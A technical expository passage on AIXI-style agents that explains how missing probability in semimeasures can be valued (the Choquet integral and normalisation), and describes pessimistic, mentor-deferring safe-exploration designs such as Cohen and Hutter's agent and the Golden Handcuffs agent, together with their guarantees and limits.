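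Wyeth and Hutter propose treating the missing probability as ignorance. The semimeasure ν then stands for a credal set, which contains every probability distribution p with

p(A) ≥ ν(A) for every event A.

Each distribution in the set keeps all the probability that ν has assigned and spreads the missing part differently over the possible continuations. In the example, the missing 0.1 could go to a reward of 0, a reward of 1 or anything in between.

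To value a policy, they use the Choquet integral, named after the mathematician Gustave Choquet. Let f be the total reward, and let ν(f ≥ b) be the probability that ν gives to a total of at least b. The integral is

∫ from 0 to ∞ of ν(f ≥ b) db + ∫ from −∞ to 0 of [ν(f ≥ b) − 1] db.

For an ordinary probability distribution, this is the expected value. With rewards from 0 to 1, the right button has probability 0.9 of paying at least b when b is between 0 and 0.4, and 0.6 when b is between 0.4 and 1. The integral is therefore

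0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.72.

On the scale from −1 to 0, only the second integral matters. The probability is 0.9 between −1 and −0.6, and 0.6 between −0.6 and 0, which gives

0.4 × (0.9 − 1) + 0.6 × (0.6 − 1) = −0.28.

This is 1 less than before, so the agent presses left on both scales. For bounded rewards, the Choquet integral equals the lowest expected value in the credal set. In the example, that value comes from giving the missing 0.1 to the worst reward, which is 0 on the first scale and −1 on the second.

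The agent could also ignore the programs that have stopped and scale up the probabilities of the rest until they add up to 1. This is called Solomonoff normalisation, after Ray Solomonoff, who invented the sequence predictor that AIXI builds on. With this method, the right button is worth 0.72/0.9 = 0.8.

| Assumption about the missing 0.1 | Right button, rewards 0 to 1 | Choice | Right button, rewards −1 to 0 | Choice |
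|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward 0 (death) | 0.72 | left | −0.18 | right |
| Lowest possible reward (Choquet) | 0.72 | left | −0.28 | left |
| Same as the rest (normalisation) | 0.80 | right | −0.20 | right |
| Highest possible reward | 0.82 | right | −0.18 | right |

*Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (2026) therefore states that any extension of its results to AIXI must specify, among other things, how to treat missing probability.

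Wyeth and Hutter prove that the Choquet integral equals AIXI's recursive value if no reward is negative and 0 is a possible reward. An AIXI with rewards between 0 and 1 is therefore already a maximin agent with respect to its missing probability.

The two values differ if 0 is not a possible reward. In Wyeth and Hutter's "perilous" environment, the agent chooses action 1 or action 2 in each cycle and gets a reward of 1 or 2 accordingly, but action 2 ends the environment half the time. The discount starts at 1/2 and halves in each cycle. Always choosing 1 has a value of 1. Always choosing 2 has a recursive value of 2/3, so an agent that treats the ending as death chooses 1. Under the Choquet integral, the agent instead assumes the worst possible rewards after an ending, but even these are 1 in every later cycle. Always choosing 2 is then worth 4/3, so the agent that assumes the worst takes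 more risk.

### What a program can compute

How the missing probability is interpreted also affects whether a program can approximate the value from below, with estimates that rise towards the true value and never exceed it. As the program runs, it finds more probability for particular percepts, so less is missing. If the missing probability counts as the worst outcome, each such change replaces that outcome with one at least as good, so the estimate never falls. If it counts as death and rewards are negative, each change replaces a 0 with something lower, so the estimate can fall.

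Wyeth and Hutter prove that the Choquet value can be approximated from below for a wide class of goals, including many that aren't sums of rewards. They say this doesn't directly improve on Leike and Hutter's approximation of AIXI, which needs only limit-computability. In a note, Wyeth describes the paper as early work, published without complete proofs.

Neither the convenience of the calculation nor the ignorance reading shows that an agent should expect the worst. Wyeth and Hutter make this point about the ignorance reading, and suggest looking for a well-justified normalisation instead. An agent can't steer towards good outcomes where it has no predictions, so it should expect to do worse there than where it can plan. This justifies some caution, but only enough to assume a mediocre value rather than the lowest possible one.

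Evidence can also reduce this kind of pessimism. AIXI's missing probability tends to 0 along the history it experiences, whereas the agent that Aryal and colleagues tested on a changing bandit would never switch arms, however often the other arm gave more reward. AIXI stays pessimistic only about actions it doesn't take, which are the ones it would have to explore.

### Pessimism about anything new

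A program can keep printing and still predict a bad future. For any simple event E, the mixture contains a program that copies the true environment until E happens and then gives the lowest reward forever. Until E happens, no percept counts against this program. Another program, about as short, gives the highest reward forever after E, so an agent that averages over programs has no general reason to fear new events, although some agents are deliberately designed to fear them.

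The agent in Cohen and Hutter's *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) assumes the worst among the environments it gives the most weight. It selects environments from its class in order of current weight, heaviest first, until they hold more than a share β of the total weight. It then follows the policy with the highest worst-case value across them. Because such an agent explores too little, it can also hand a decision to a mentor, as Mentee does. It always does so if the worst-case value of every policy is 0. Otherwise, it draws one environment and one model of the mentor at random from its beliefs, and is more likely to defer if the mentor would do much better there than the agent's own worst case.

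The agent provably does at least as well as the mentor eventually, and its probability of asking the mentor tends to 0. The proof assumes that the true environment and the mentor's policy are in the agent's classes, and that true rewards stay above some positive minimum.

Their safety theorem concerns any event E that a program can recognise quickly enough. Let w_E be the prior weight of the environment that copies the true one until E and pays 0 forever afterwards. With probability at least

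1 − (1 − β)/w_E,

the agent never causes E for the first time, unless the mentor chooses the action. The designers don't have to know what E is. If E is a disaster that the mentor would never cause, the agent probably won't cause it either.

The guarantee requires the agent to be extremely pessimistic. If w_E is 2^(−20), or about one in a million, the agent must consider environments that cover all but about a hundred-millionth of its total weight for a 99% guarantee. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone at first, which would raise the weight of the true environment and its pessimistic copies.

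The agent can still improve on its mentor. In one example, the mentor chooses heads or tails by tossing a fair coin, although heads gives a reward of 1 and tails only 1/2. The agent chooses heads more than half the time in the long run, however close β is to 1.

### The Golden Handcuffs agent

The Golden Handcuffs agent, proposed in 2026, gets a similar effect from an ordinary average. True rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior also allows a reward of −L, where L is a large number. With L = 99, rescaling this range to run from 0 to 1 puts every reward the agent has received between 0.99 and 1. Under this prior, a new event could therefore lower the reward far more than it could raise it.

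Suppose the agent gives probability q to getting −L forever from now on. With values scaled so that a constant reward of 1 is worth 1, its expected value is at most

(1 − q) × 1 + q × (−L) = 1 − (L + 1)q.

With L = 999, a probability of only 0.002 brings this down to −1, the threshold at which the agent hands control to a mentor. A program that switches to the highest reward can't offset the loss, because that reward is only 1. The same threat kept a dogmatic AIXI on an arbitrary policy, but here it keeps the agent close to what its mentors have already done.

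The safety theorem measures how new a history is by the probability that a random program, reading the history as input, halts exactly at its end. That probability is high at points that are easy to specify, such as the first time a simple event happens. If E has a description of K(E) bits, the agent never causes E before a mentor does, provided that

L ≥ 2^(K(E) + C),

where C is a constant that depends on the universal computer. Each extra bit in the description of E therefore doubles the required L. Unlike Cohen and Hutter's theorem, this one holds with certainty and doesn't require the true environment to be in the class. But it protects only against events that some program can always recognise, and it prevents a disaster only if the mentors never cause it.

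Mentors also do the exploring, taking over at random for short periods that start less and less often. With a discount factor of 0.9, the theorem allows these periods to take up as many as 345,000 of the first million cycles, but only about 52 million of the first billion. A second theorem states that the agent's regret relative to its best mentor grows more slowly than time. This theorem assumes that the true environment is in the class and keeps producing rewards of at least 0 forever, which means the agent can't die. Regret here is relative to what a mentor could achieve from the agent's current position, so it excludes reward lost by falling into a trap earlier.

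### Protection against exploration

Giving the agent more protection weakens its performance guarantee. Suppose we want to cover events of about 20 bits, ignore the constant C and set L to about two million. If the true environment has a prior weight of 2^(−50) and the discount factor is 0.9, the agent may hand over control for safety in as many as 700 million cycles. Because that number is finite, the share of such cycles tends to 0, but it is far longer than most lifetimes. The regret bound contains a term proportional to L², and with a single mentor it guarantees nothing until the agent has run for more than 10^44 cycles. The agent might do much better than these upper limits, but it isn't computable, so nobody can run it to find out.

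Neither design can distinguish good untried actions from bad ones. Suppose pressing both buttons at once would give a reward of 1 forever, but no mentor ever tries it. A sufficiently cautious agent will never try it either. An asymptotically optimal agent would eventually try it, but would also try everything else, including actions that destroy the agent.

Suppose the mentor always cooperates in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. "The agent defects" is a very simple event, so with a large enough L the agent never defects. Like the cautious variant of Sunehag and Hutter's optimistic agent, it then gets 0.6 per round whether its partner never forgives or always cooperates, and it never finds out which partner it has. If the mentor defects even once against the unforgiving partner, the agent is trapped however cautious it is.
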